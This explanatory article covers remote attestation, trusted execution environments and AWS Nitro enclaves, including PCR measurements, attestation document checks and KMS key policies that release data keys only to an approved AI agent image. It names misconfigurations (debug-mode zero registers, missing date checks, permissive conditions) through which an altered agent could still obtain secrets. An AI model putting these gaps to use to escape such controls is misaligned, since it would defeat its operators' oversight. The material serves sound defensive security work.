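# Hardware attestation and trusted execution environments as a control on which software may run

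## What attestation proves, and three ways to control software with it

In remote attestation, a computer produces signed evidence of the software it has started, which someone elsewhere can check. The evidence usually covers a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the computer whose memory and code the hardware isolates from the machine's other software. Cloud customers load a program into a TEE on a rented server and check the evidence before sending the program medical records, passwords or the weights of an AI model.

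The same procedure can restrict software if a bank, a key server or a network operator refuses every machine that fails to prove it runs an approved program. The restriction comes from the party that acts on the attestation, which is itself only a report.

### The layers of a rented server

The host is the company that owns the physical machines and rents them out. The tenant is the customer who rents a machine, usually a virtual one, and chooses what to run on it. Several layers lie between the tenant's program and the chip, and they start in order, beginning with the one closest to the chip.

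| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, with boot code in read-only memory | Runs first at power-on and loads the next stage | The manufacturer designs it, the host owns it |
| Firmware | Sets up memory and devices, then loads a bootloader | Host |
| Hypervisor | Divides the physical machine into virtual machines | Host |
| Virtual machine | Gives the tenant what looks like an ordinary computer, with its own operating system | Tenant |
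| Application | Does the work, for instance as a web service or an AI agent | Tenant |

The hypervisor matters most to the tenant's privacy. Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that in a standard setup the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine, so anyone who controls it can read that memory. For AI agents, this means a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can read the language model's weights and the user's data in plain text, whatever protections the application has (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). More generally, customers who move to the cloud can no longer see or control the platform their software runs on, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

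A TEE is meant to take the host's software out of that position. On many platforms, the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that no software on the machine can reach. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but anyone who reads the TEE's memory through it sees only ciphertext and the pattern of addresses the program uses. A TEE that holds a single application is called an enclave, as in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine.

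### Hashes, signatures and the chain of trust

Attestation relies on four standard pieces of cryptography:

- A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
- A digital signature is a value calculated from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.
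- A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. In a certificate chain, each certificate vouches for the key that signed the next, starting from a root key that the checker already accepts. For a TEE, the root key usually belongs to the chip's manufacturer.
- A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checker sends and expects back inside the signed message. Its return shows that the signing took place after the checker sent it, which rules out an old recording.

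A measurement is a hash of software or configuration. During boot, each stage measures the next before running it. The read-only code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), and so on. NIST calls this the chain of trust.

The measurements need a home that later software cannot rewrite. On many servers this is a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value into such a register. It can only extend it:

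new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero, the read-only code extends it with the bootloader's hash, and the bootloader then extends it with the kernel's. The final value depends on both hashes and on their order. A malicious bootloader can't keep its own hash out of the register, because the read-only code puts it there before the bootloader runs. To reach the value that a normal boot would produce, the bootloader would have to find an input that hashes to exactly that value, which nobody can feasibly do.

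The first link in the chain is the root of trust, a key or component that nothing measures and everyone assumes is trustworthy. NIST advises keeping it as small as possible, since every part of it has to be trusted without being checked. Putting it in read-only memory makes it hard for an attacker to change, but also prevents the manufacturer from patching it.

### The parties to an attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out a common vocabulary in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body for the internet, published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It has five main roles:

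- The attester is the machine or TEE that produces evidence about itself. This evidence is the attestation document, which some platforms call a report or a quote.
- The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to grant access.
- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly.
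- The reference value provider supplies the measurements that count as acceptable. This is often whoever built the software and can calculate its hash in advance.

One organisation can fill several roles. The verifier's owner sets the rules for what counts as good evidence, and the relying party's owner sets the rules for what a good result entitles the attester to.

One use case in the RFC is a manufacturer that wants to protect a machine-learning model on devices it has sold. The same exchange works on a rented server. For example, a developer could store an encrypted model there and keep the decryption key on its own server.

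1. A program in the TEE generates a fresh pair of keys and sends the developer's key server a request for the decryption key.
2. The key server gets a nonce from the verifier and passes it on.
3. The TEE's hardware combines the program's measurement, the nonce and the new public key in an attestation document, and signs it.
4. The key server forwards the document, unread, to the verifier.
5. The verifier makes three checks, which Bicakci (2026) lists in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*: that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, that the measurement matches a reference value, and that the nonce is fresh.
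6. The verifier signs a result and returns it to the key server.
7. The key server applies the developer's policy. If the result satisfies it, the server encrypts the decryption key with the public key from step 3 and sends it. Only the program in the TEE holds the matching private key, so the host can carry the message but cannot open it.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after an employer who sends an applicant's claims to someone else for checking. In their passport model, the attester itself collects the result from the verifier and can present it to many relying parties, as a traveller does with a passport. In both models, the relying party treats the attester as non-compliant until it has an authentic result that satisfies its policy.

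A successful request establishes only that, after the nonce went out, a key certified by the manufacturer signed a statement that code with a certain hash had started in a TEE. The measurement may be much older than the signature, for example if the machine took it at boot weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also note that the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) stressed that a hash only distinguishes one program from another and doesn't indicate whether a program is good or bad. Bicakci, who proposes running an AI reviewer of grant applications inside a TEE, describes a similar limit. Applicants could confirm that the declared model and scoring rules processed their unaltered proposal, but they would need other means to find out whether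 the score was fair.

### Recording, refusing and withholding

There are three ways to use measurements to control software, and they are easy to confuse because the same machine often has all of them.

Measured boot records which software started. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, an O'Reilly extract on trusted computing platforms, uses the older name "authenticated boot" and explains that the platform may end up in any state, which the registers and a log will record.

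Secure boot blocks unapproved software during startup. On most PCs and servers, the firmware holds a deny list and an allow list, each made up of certificates and hashes. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware blocks a boot program that matches the deny list, runs one that matches the allow list, and blocks one that matches neither. Two further sets of keys control changes to the lists, so whoever holds those keys decides what may boot. On most machines the default lists follow Microsoft's decisions about which software to sign, but owners can substitute their own lists. The firmware checks only as far as the bootloader, which must then check the kernel. Some operating systems also check drivers and other kernel components, but secure boot does not ordinarily cover applications.

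Secure boot acts locally and cannot by itself prove its state to an outsider. A TPM can help by recording the secure boot settings in one of its registers, but an attestation scheme may well ignore that register. NSA warns administrators not to assume that secure boot is on just because TPM attestation is in use. The machine's own status display can also be wrong. On computers infected with BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in a Windows bootloader, secure boot still appeared to be active and enforcing after the attackers had disabled it from the bootloader onwards.

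Key release lets the software start but withholds a secret from it until an attestation check succeeds, as in the request for the model key above. NIST describes a cloud version in which the customer encrypts an entire workload before uploading it, and a "key broker" releases the decryption key only if the server's attestation is satisfactory. In this version, a refusal does stop the workload from starting, because the server can't run it while it is encrypted. The same method can withhold things other than keys. Forough and colleagues mention permission to use a tool and acceptance of another agent's results, and Birkholz and colleagues give the example of industrial equipment that accepts commands only from software that complies with policy.

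Suppose a company has approved one version of an AI agent and keeps its customer database encrypted, and someone starts an altered version of the agent on one of its servers. With measured boot alone, assuming the chain of measurements extends as far as the application, the altered agent runs and a register holds an unfamiliar value. Nobody finds out unless a verifier requests an attestation document, and logging the mismatch does not stop the agent. An allow-list that the operating system enforced on applications, similar to secure boot, would prevent the agent from starting. Key release would let it start but not decrypt the database.

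Denying an altered agent access to the database hinders it only if it needs the database. The key server's refusal has no effect on an agent that brings its own passwords or whose task requires no secret from the company. Key release is therefore a stronger control when the software needs more from parties that check attestation.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces the machine to reboot unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results showing that the system is healthy. Their purpose was to defeat malware that keeps control of a device by preventing it from restarting. The watchdog is a relying party, but unlike other relying parties, it can interrupt a program that requests nothing from another party.

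### The trusted computing dispute

Most of these ideas took shape in projects for personal computers. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group that later became the Trusted Computing Group, specified a security chip for the motherboard. Microsoft worked on matching software, first called Palladium and later the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. Microsoft (2003) announced in a technical FAQ that the software would ship with the Windows version code-named Longhorn. Its four main features were remote attestation, isolated memory, protected input and output, and sealed storage, which ties an encryption key to one program on one machine.

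The security researcher Ross Anderson published a critical FAQ and announced it to a cryptography mailing list on 26 June 2002 (Anderson 2002). The revised edition, *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson 2003), argued that the specification would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. It also described a change in the design, from what is now called secure boot to measured boot with key release. In the first design, the chip supervised the boot so that the PC ended up with known hardware and software. In the later design, the chip passively stored a hash of what had started and released decryption keys only if the hash was right. An owner could still run any software, but a Disney film would play only in a player that Disney had approved. Anderson did not think this made the scheme much milder, because people would need the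 keys to open the films and documents they wanted.

Schoen's complaint was narrower. He thought isolated memory and sealed storage were good for security, as was attestation when it warned owners that a virus had altered their software, but he objected that the design treated the owner as one more attacker. Some banks at the time "required" Microsoft's browser, and customers got round the rule by setting another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, which attestation would prevent. Schoen thought it useful that outsiders had no reliable way to tell what software people were running, because this had always kept them from forcing a choice of software on anyone. The EFF paper proposed keeping the hardware but changing the design so that the owner's wishes always prevailed.

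Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, rejected the whole plan in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, calling it "treacherous computing" and predicting that it could make free operating systems impossible to use. *tcpa rebuttal*, a reply to Anderson, defended the technology by comparing it to encryption, which protects good and bad uses alike. It also objected that Anderson had treated the TCPA chip, Palladium and copy protection as the same thing. That is a fair answer to the claim that the chip is harmful in itself, but it does not address Schoen's argument about what companies with market power would do once they could check which software a computer was running.

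For a long time they could not do much. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPM a total failure for copy protection and saw no immediate reason to keep it out of computers. A 2022 postscript reversed this. The newer TPM 2 supported remote attestation, and on Android phones Google's Play Integrity service was already attesting whether the operating system was official. As a result, some banking apps would not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. This closely resembles the bank example of 2003, except that there is no workaround.

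In the cloud, the same mechanism serves the tenant, an outsider who wants to know what the host's machine is running. A design that treats the machine's owner as a possible attacker suits the tenant, because the owner is now the host. Gloria Z attributes much of the growth of interest in TEEs to cloud computing, where the operator has privileged access to the chip. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations had such systems in production and another 57% were piloting or testing them. Used this way, attestation restrains the host and leaves the tenant free to choose the software. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a person runs an AI agent in an AWS Nitro enclave and uses attestation to check that the enclave started exactly the software image that person had prepared. The agent's prompts still leave the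 enclave for the company that runs the language model, which can read them.

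## How an AWS Nitro enclave is measured and attested

The host in the last example is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Its EC2 service rents out virtual machines, which AWS calls instances. Modern instances run on the Nitro System, which AWS divides into three parts. Nitro Cards are separate hardware that handles storage, networking and overall control of the server. The Nitro Security Chip supports the server's secure boot and protects its firmware from unauthorised changes. The Nitro Hypervisor, which is deliberately small, divides processors and memory among the instances. AWS launched the system in 2017 and added enclaves in 2020, according to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), a set of slides by an AWS vice president.

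A Nitro enclave is a small virtual machine that the tenant splits off from an ordinary instance, called the parent instance. The host's hypervisor isolates the enclave, whereas many other TEEs rely on encrypted memory to keep the hypervisor out.

### From image file to running enclave

The tenant first packs the application into a Docker image, a common format for bundling a program with the files it needs. AWS's command-line tool, nitro-cli, turns this into an enclave image file. The security company Trail of Bits took the format apart for *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024). After a header with a checksum, the file contains:

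- the Linux kernel
- the command line that the kernel receives at boot
- a first ramdisk (an archive that serves as a file system in memory), with a startup program called init and the driver for requesting attestation documents
- a second ramdisk, with the tenant's application, its files and its settings
- metadata about the build
- optionally, a signature and the certificate of whoever signed

AWS supplies the kernel, init and the driver as prebuilt binaries. Trail of Bits compared copies from an EC2 instance, from AWS's public code repository and from a build that Trail of Bits made from AWS's source code. The first two kernels matched, and the third probably differed only because of its configuration. For both init and the driver, all three hashes differed. These differences don't show tampering, but a tenant who wants to know what the programs do must analyse them or trust AWS. Attestation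 can confirm that the same binary is running again, even if nobody has examined it.

At the end of the build, nitro-cli prints the first three measurements, PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, so the tenant has reference values before the image runs. The build needs no Nitro hardware, so it can run on an offline machine.

The tenant then starts the enclave from the parent instance. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves*, a driver on the parent sets aside at least 64 MiB of memory and some processor cores, which the parent cannot use while the enclave runs. The parent must keep processor 0. The driver loads the image into the reserved memory and has the Nitro Hypervisor boot it. Once init is running, it connects to port 9000 on the parent and sends the single value 0xb7 to signal that the enclave has booted.

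A running enclave has no disk, no network card and no way for anyone to log in. It can communicate only with its parent instance, through a local socket. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, not even the parent's root user can read the enclave's memory, and enclaves cannot communicate with one another. A parent can have up to four enclaves, which end when the parent stops.

An AI agent in an enclave can therefore reach the internet only if a program on the parent instance forwards its traffic. If the agent encrypts that traffic, the program can't read it but can still delay or drop it. Whoever controls the parent instance can also shut the agent down at any time.

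### The six measurements

A Nitro measurement is a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six registers, and Trail of Bits published formulas that show which parts of the image go into the first three.

| Register | What it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The kernel, the boot command line and both ramdisks | Image |
| PCR1 | The kernel, the boot command line and the first ramdisk | Image |
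| PCR2 | The second ramdisk, which holds the application | Image |
| PCR3 | The parent's IAM role, an identity that determines what the instance may do within AWS | Parent instance |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | Parent instance |
| PCR8 | The certificate that goes with the image's signature | Signing certificate |

The tenant can calculate PCR3 once the role exists, but has to launch the parent instance to learn its ID before calculating PCR4. AWS's *nitro-cli pcr* describes a command that calculates PCR8 from the certificate.

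The general formula is the extend operation of a TPM:

new PCR = SHA-384(old PCR ‖ SHA-384(new data))

For PCR2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The register starts as 48 zero bytes.
2. SHA-384 of the second ramdisk gives a 48-byte hash.
3. The zeros and this hash, joined end to end, make 96 bytes.
4. SHA-384 of those 96 bytes gives the final PCR2. For AWS's "hello-world" sample application, it begins with 0f0ac32c.

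PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 take only one extension each, because the whole image is already in memory when the enclave boots.

PCR3 and PCR4 do not follow this formula. AWS's worked examples add the plain text of the role's name or the instance ID to the 48 zero bytes without hashing it first. The role `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver` gives a PCR3 that begins with 78fce75d. A verifier that hashed the name first would calculate a different reference value and reject every genuine enclave.

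If someone changes one character in an instruction file of the tenant's AI agent and rebuilds the image with everything else the same, the second ramdisk differs by one byte, and PCR0 and PCR2 take completely different values. PCR1 stays the same because the kernel, command line and first ramdisk have not changed. PCR3 and PCR4 stay the same on the same parent instance, and so does PCR8 if the new signature uses the same certificate. The register values don't reveal the size of the change, so a corrected typo and a backdoor both appear only as unfamiliar values.

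| Change | Registers that change |
|---|---|
| One byte of the application | PCR0 and PCR2 |
| The kernel, boot command line or init | PCR0 and PCR1 |
| A different role on the parent at launch | PCR3 |
| A different parent instance with the same role | PCR4 |
| A different signing certificate | PCR8 |
| Build metadata only | None |

A verifier that requires a specific PCR0 value accepts only one build of one image. If it checks PCR8 instead, it accepts every image signed with the matching private key, including later versions. The tenant can then update the application without changing the access policy, but has to guard the signing key, as Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) points out. The same article warns that PCR3 records the parent instance's role at launch, although the tenant can change that role later.

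Trail of Bits also found a weakness in PCR0. The hash covers the sections joined end to end, with no boundaries marked between them, so moving bytes from the beginning of the second ramdisk to the end of the first leaves PCR0 unchanged. The company knew of no way to exploit this, but advised verifiers to check PCR1 and PCR2 too, since both would change. It also advised against using nitro-cli's "describe-eif" command to measure an image from an untrusted source, because the command reads the file differently from the hypervisor and may report different values. Safer options are to build the image from source, or to start it and get the measurements from the hypervisor.

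### The attestation document

Only software inside the enclave can request an attestation document. It does so through a device called the Nitro Security Module, and the hypervisor creates and signs the document. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* gives its fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `module_id` | Identifies the Nitro module that issued the document |
| `timestamp` | The time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
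| `digest` | The hash function behind the registers, SHA-384 |
| `pcrs` | The number and value of every locked register |
| `certificate` | The certificate for the key that signed the document |
| `cabundle` | The certificates above it in the chain, starting with the root |
| `public_key` (optional) | A key that the recipient can use to encrypt a reply |
| `user_data` (optional) | Any other data that the application wants to have signed |
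| `nonce` (optional) | The nonce that the verifier sent |

The application supplies the three optional fields. The signature shows that an enclave with these measurements supplied the data in them, but not that the data is true.

Rust Digger's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process*, a copy of an AWS technical document, explains what the optional fields are for. The nonce and the public key serve the same purposes as in the earlier request for a model's decryption key. Encrypting a secret with the public key does not prevent someone from replaying the document, but it keeps the secret safe if they do. The user data can contain the details of a request, so that nobody can attach the document to a different request. An enclave can also use this field to attest that it has finished a task.

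The attestation document is encoded in CBOR, a compact binary format, inside a standard signature wrapper called COSE. The wrapper has four parts: a header that names the signature algorithm, a second header that Nitro leaves empty, the document, and the signature. According to Gonzalez's *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, the document is usually about 5 KiB without the optional fields. The signature uses a 384-bit elliptic curve and is 96 bytes long.

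The certificate for the signing key expires three hours after AWS issues it. One or more intermediate certificates link it to AWS's root certificate for Nitro Enclaves, which is valid for 30 years. AWS publishes the root certificate and a fingerprint for checking a downloaded copy.

### What a verifier checks

AWS's Key Management Service can check these documents, as the next section describes. Anyone who uses another service has to build the checks. Steps 1 to 4 below follow the order in AWS's documentation, and the last two apply the verifier's own requirements.

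1. Decode the CBOR data and confirm that it has the four-part COSE structure.
2. Extract the document and confirm that all six mandatory fields are there, with permitted types and sizes.
3. Follow the chain from the document's certificate up to AWS's root certificate. Every certificate must be within its dates. The lowest must be valid for signing data, and those above it for signing other certificates.
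4. Use the public key in the document's certificate to check the signature on the document.
5. Compare the registers with the reference values.
6. Confirm that the nonce is the one the verifier sent, and that nobody has used it before.

Any Nitro enclave can pass the first four steps, including one that an attacker has started from an ordinary AWS account. These steps show only that AWS signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. The comparison in step 5 distinguishes an enclave running the approved application from any other enclave on AWS.

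Step 3 can go wrong in several ways. The document's certificate bundle includes a root certificate, but a verifier that trusted that copy would also accept a chain made by a forger. Gonzalez's sample code avoids this by skipping the bundled root and loading AWS's root from a separate file. The same code sets the cryptographic library to ignore certificate dates, although the accompanying text says that the verifier should check them. Someone who copied the code without adding a date check would accept a document whose certificate had expired long ago. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off revocation lists, which would normally identify certificates withdrawn early. Without those lists, the date check is what limits how long a stolen signing key can be used.

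### Debug mode

An enclave is hard to troubleshoot because nobody can log in or see what it prints. For testing, AWS offers a debug mode that lets the tenant read the enclave's console output from the parent instance. AWS's *nitro-cli console* works only with enclaves started in this mode. Every register in a debug-mode enclave's attestation document is all zeros, so the enclave can't pass for the production version of the same image.

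AWS warns that attestation documents produced in debug mode, where the registers are all zeros, "can't be used for cryptographic attestation". The verifier has to enforce this because the hypervisor still produces a document in the usual format. A verifier that checks only the signature will not detect the zeros. A verifier that does check the registers will still accept the document if a developer tested the application in debug mode and copied the register values from that run into the allow-list. It would then also accept any other program in debug mode, including one written to print the secrets it receives.

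The remedy is to reject every enclave document in which PCR0 is all zeros. This would not affect any approved image, since nobody can feasibly build an image whose normal PCR0 is all zeros.

### Whether AWS checks the image against a list

AWS's documentation does not describe a list of approved enclave images, or any check of a tenant's image against such a list before AWS starts it. In its Nitro Enclaves FAQ, AWS tells customers that they can "develop and run any processing workloads".

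The hypervisor runs some checks at startup. When Trail of Bits altered valid image files and tried to run them, the hypervisor refused any with a wrong checksum but accepted some with damaged archives, extra data between sections or sections in an unusual order. For a signed image, it validates the first signature and ignores the rest. AWS says an enclave won't start if its signing certificate has expired.

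These checks test whether the file is intact and its signature is valid. Signing is optional, and under AWS's instructions tenants create their own certificate with OpenSSL, a free cryptographic tool. A valid signature therefore links the image to whoever holds the tenant's key and doesn't require AWS's approval. An altered agent would start normally with a new signature or with none.

AWS restricts which software can run on the layers below the tenant. The security firm NCC Group reviewed AWS's claim that its hosts (the physical servers) can run only tested and signed software delivered through an authorised deployment service. This restriction covers AWS's own code and doesn't limit which applications the tenant can run.

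### NitroTPM and ordinary instances

Many applications are unsuited to an enclave because they need a disk or a network connection, or are too large to rebuild. For these, AWS introduced EC2 instance attestation in September 2025, which covers a whole instance and also works on instances with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). Tenants could already configure an instance so that their own administrators had no access to it, but before this they could not verify that a particular instance was configured that way.

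The tenant first builds an Attestable AMI. An AMI, or Amazon Machine Image, is the template from which an instance starts. An Attestable AMI comes with a hash of its entire contents, including the applications and boot process, as AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains. When the instance boots, NitroTPM, the Nitro System's version of a trusted platform module, records measurements of the instance's initial boot state, which a verifier can compare with the reference values.

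A NitroTPM attestation document has almost the same format as an enclave's, and AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives the same root certificate for both. But the registers appear in a field called `nitrotpm_pcrs`, and their numbers have different meanings. PCR0 identifies the whole image in an enclave. In NitroTPM, PCR0 and PCR1 hold constant values so that AWS can safely update the early boot code, so they cannot be used to identify the tenant's software. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists PCR4, PCR7 and PCR12 as the registers that identify an Attestable AMI. PCR4 covers the boot manager's code, PCR7 covers the secure boot policy, and PCR12 belongs to a range set aside for the operating system. AWS recommends checking PCR4 and PCR12 for a standard boot, and PCR7 for secure boot.

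AWS's tool for calculating these reference values originally left out PCR12, so access policies built from its output could leave that register unchecked. Miggo, a security company, lists the flaw in its vulnerability database. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added PCR12 with an expected value of all zeros, which is correct for an attestable instance. In an enclave's PCR0, however, zeros are a sign of debug mode.

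### AWS as both host and root of trust

AWS owns the key at the end of the certificate chain, the server, the hypervisor that isolates the enclave, and the software that measures it. Trail of Bits concluded that tenants must trust AWS completely. A malicious AWS, or an attacker who took over its systems, could sign false measurements or read an enclave's memory. Trail of Bits contrasted this with Intel's SGX, an enclave technology in which Intel holds the attestation key and a cloud provider runs the machines, so the provider can't sign a false document with Intel's key.

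Nitro attestation is still useful to people who trust AWS but not its customer. For example, a hospital might send patient records to a company that analyses them in an enclave. The hospital can check which program will receive the records, and the company's administrators can't read them in the enclave's memory or swap in another program unnoticed. AWS has no obvious reason to lie to the hospital on the company's behalf. Attestation is weaker evidence for a tenant who wants to hide an AI agent's data from AWS, because AWS supplies that evidence. A regulator who wanted proof of what AWS was running on its own servers would have the same problem.

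AWS says its staff have no means of access. Wilson states that no system or person can log in to a Nitro server or read an instance's memory, and that AWS's service terms make the restrictions on operators legally binding. According to the slides, NCC Group's 2023 review affirmed AWS's security claims about the system, though confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". The service terms and the outside review give customers reasons to trust AWS, but a verifier cannot test either when it receives an attestation document.

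### Formal verification of the isolation engine

AWS has also used mathematical proof to support its claims about isolation. On servers with Graviton5, its latest processor, it has moved the most critical work of the Nitro Hypervisor into a small component called the Nitro Isolation Engine, which became generally available in June 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and how resources are shared, but it no longer has direct access to the virtual machines' contents. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the hypervisor must go through the engine for any operation that touches a virtual machine's state, and that the engine checks each request first.

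The engine is written in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, which makes it easier to reason about mathematically. AWS's researchers proved properties of it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. When Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced the work that December, the models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines. By the general release they had grown to 330,000. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, groups the results under four headings:

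- Confidentiality and integrity: no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Functional correctness: each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires.
- Absence of runtime errors: the code never stops because of an unexpected fault.
- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

The proof of confidentiality relies on noninterference, which requires that two states that look the same to an observer before a step still look the same after it. Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines, each with one public and one private register. The observer sees only the public registers, which start with the same value. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 only if the private register has a certain value. If their private values differ, the public registers may no longer match,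 and the observer learns something about the private values. The engine's proof allows exceptions only for information that the engine is permitted to release.

The proofs cover only part of what the engine does. According to a 2026 conference paper by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, they cover the operations for managing virtual machines and their power, various utility operations, and some of the handling of memory faults and other interruptions. They did not yet cover the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which passes hardware signals to virtual machines. The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly.

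All four results concern isolation and the correctness of the engine's code. AWS has announced no proof that the hypervisor measures enclave images correctly or signs only accurate attestation documents. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. They could then confirm what AWS had proved, but a tenant would still have to trust AWS that a particular server was running the same code. An enclave's six registers measure the tenant's image, the parent instance and the signing certificate, but not the hypervisor.

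## Who checks the measurements, and what they can withhold

For a Nitro enclave, AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can be both verifier and relying party. KMS creates, stores and uses encryption keys on customers' behalf. It allows or refuses the use of a key according to the key policy, which the key's owner writes.

### How KMS answers an enclave

According to Trail of Bits, the main keys in KMS never leave the service, which encrypts at most 4,096 bytes at a time. To protect anything larger, a customer asks KMS for a separate data key. KMS returns two copies, one in plain text and one encrypted under the main key. The customer encrypts a file with the plain copy, deletes that copy and stores the encrypted one beside the file. Anyone who wants to read the file later has to ask KMS to decrypt the data key.

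Suppose the company with the approved AI agent and the encrypted customer database runs its agent in a Nitro enclave. AWS advises customers to encrypt their data before sending it to the parent instance or the enclave, and then to write the key policy from the enclave's measurements. When the agent starts, it gets access to the database as follows:

1. The agent's program generates a key pair and requests an attestation document that contains the public key.
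2. It prepares a `Decrypt` request with the encrypted data key and puts the attestation document in a field called `Recipient`. The request also needs ordinary AWS credentials.
3. The parent instance forwards the request.
4. KMS checks the document's signature and age. Only AWS's own signature counts, and AWS does not let customers supply a signing certificate of their own.
5. KMS compares the registers in the document with the conditions in the key policy.
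6. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key. The reply carries the result in a field called `CiphertextForRecipient` and leaves the usual plaintext field empty.
7. The agent decrypts the data key with its private key and opens the database.

An altered agent has a different PCR0, so KMS rejects its request at step 5 and the database stays unreadable. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records the register values of attested requests, so the company can see afterwards which images used the key.

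Only five KMS operations accept an attestation document: `Decrypt`, `DeriveSharedSecret`, `GenerateDataKey`, `GenerateDataKeyPair` and `GenerateRandom`. `Encrypt` and `ReEncrypt` do not, so a policy cannot limit them to an approved enclave.

### A policy that names one image

This statement would let the company's agent decrypt its data key:

```json
{
  "Sid": "ApprovedAgentOnly",
  "Effect": "Allow",
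  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/agent-runner"},
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "<PCR0 of the approved image>"
    }
  }
}
```

`Sid` is only a label. `Principal` names the AWS role whose credentials must accompany the request. The asterisk after `Resource` means the key the policy belongs to. The condition limits the permission to requests whose attestation document contains the right PCR0, which AWS also calls `ImageSha384`. The company would replace the text in angle brackets with the 96 hexadecimal digits the build tool printed.

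Other registers have their own condition keys, such as `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR3`. If a statement has conditions on several registers, the request must satisfy all of them. If it lists several values for one register, the request needs to match only one.

According to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, these conditions are "effective only when" the request includes a signed attestation document. With the statement above, KMS still refuses a request that lacks the document, because a missing PCR0 does not equal the approved one and KMS refuses any request that no statement allows.

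Other ways of writing the condition have different results. Under AWS's general policy rules, a missing value fails a test for equality but passes a test for inequality. It also passes any test whose name ends in `IfExists`. AWS provides these tests for values that only some requests contain.

| Effect | Condition on PCR0 | Result for a request with no attestation document |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Equals the approved value | The statement gives no permission |
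| Allow | Equals the approved value, if it exists | The statement gives permission |
| Allow | Differs from a banned value | The statement gives permission |
| Deny | Equals a banned value | The statement does not block it |
| Deny | Differs from the approved value | The statement blocks it |

A developer might use the third form to keep out debug-mode enclaves, by allowing every PCR0 except all zeros. But that policy would also let an ordinary program with the right credentials decrypt the data key outside any enclave. Anyone can similarly avoid the fourth form, a list of withdrawn images, by leaving out the attestation document.

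The last form is a useful safeguard, because in AWS a Deny overrides every Allow:

```json
{
  "Sid": "BlockUnattestedUse",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:ReEncrypt*"],
  "Principal": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "<PCR0 of the approved image>"
    }
  }
}
```

`ReEncrypt` requests never carry an attestation document, so this statement always blocks them. The list of actions has to stay short because `kms:*` would also block requests to edit the policy or delete the key, which carry no document either, and the company would lock itself out.

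### Mistakes that empty the control

An approved agent works whether or not the policy has a condition, so a missing condition causes no errors. The gap shows only when a request that should fail, such as one from an altered image, succeeds. The condition is easy to leave out because AWS supplies a default policy if the customer doesn't provide one. AWS's *Default key policy* explains that a key created through the programming interface gets a single statement allowing the account that owns the key to perform every KMS action (`kms:*`). In the web console, the customer can also choose key users, and the default statement for them allows decryption without any condition.

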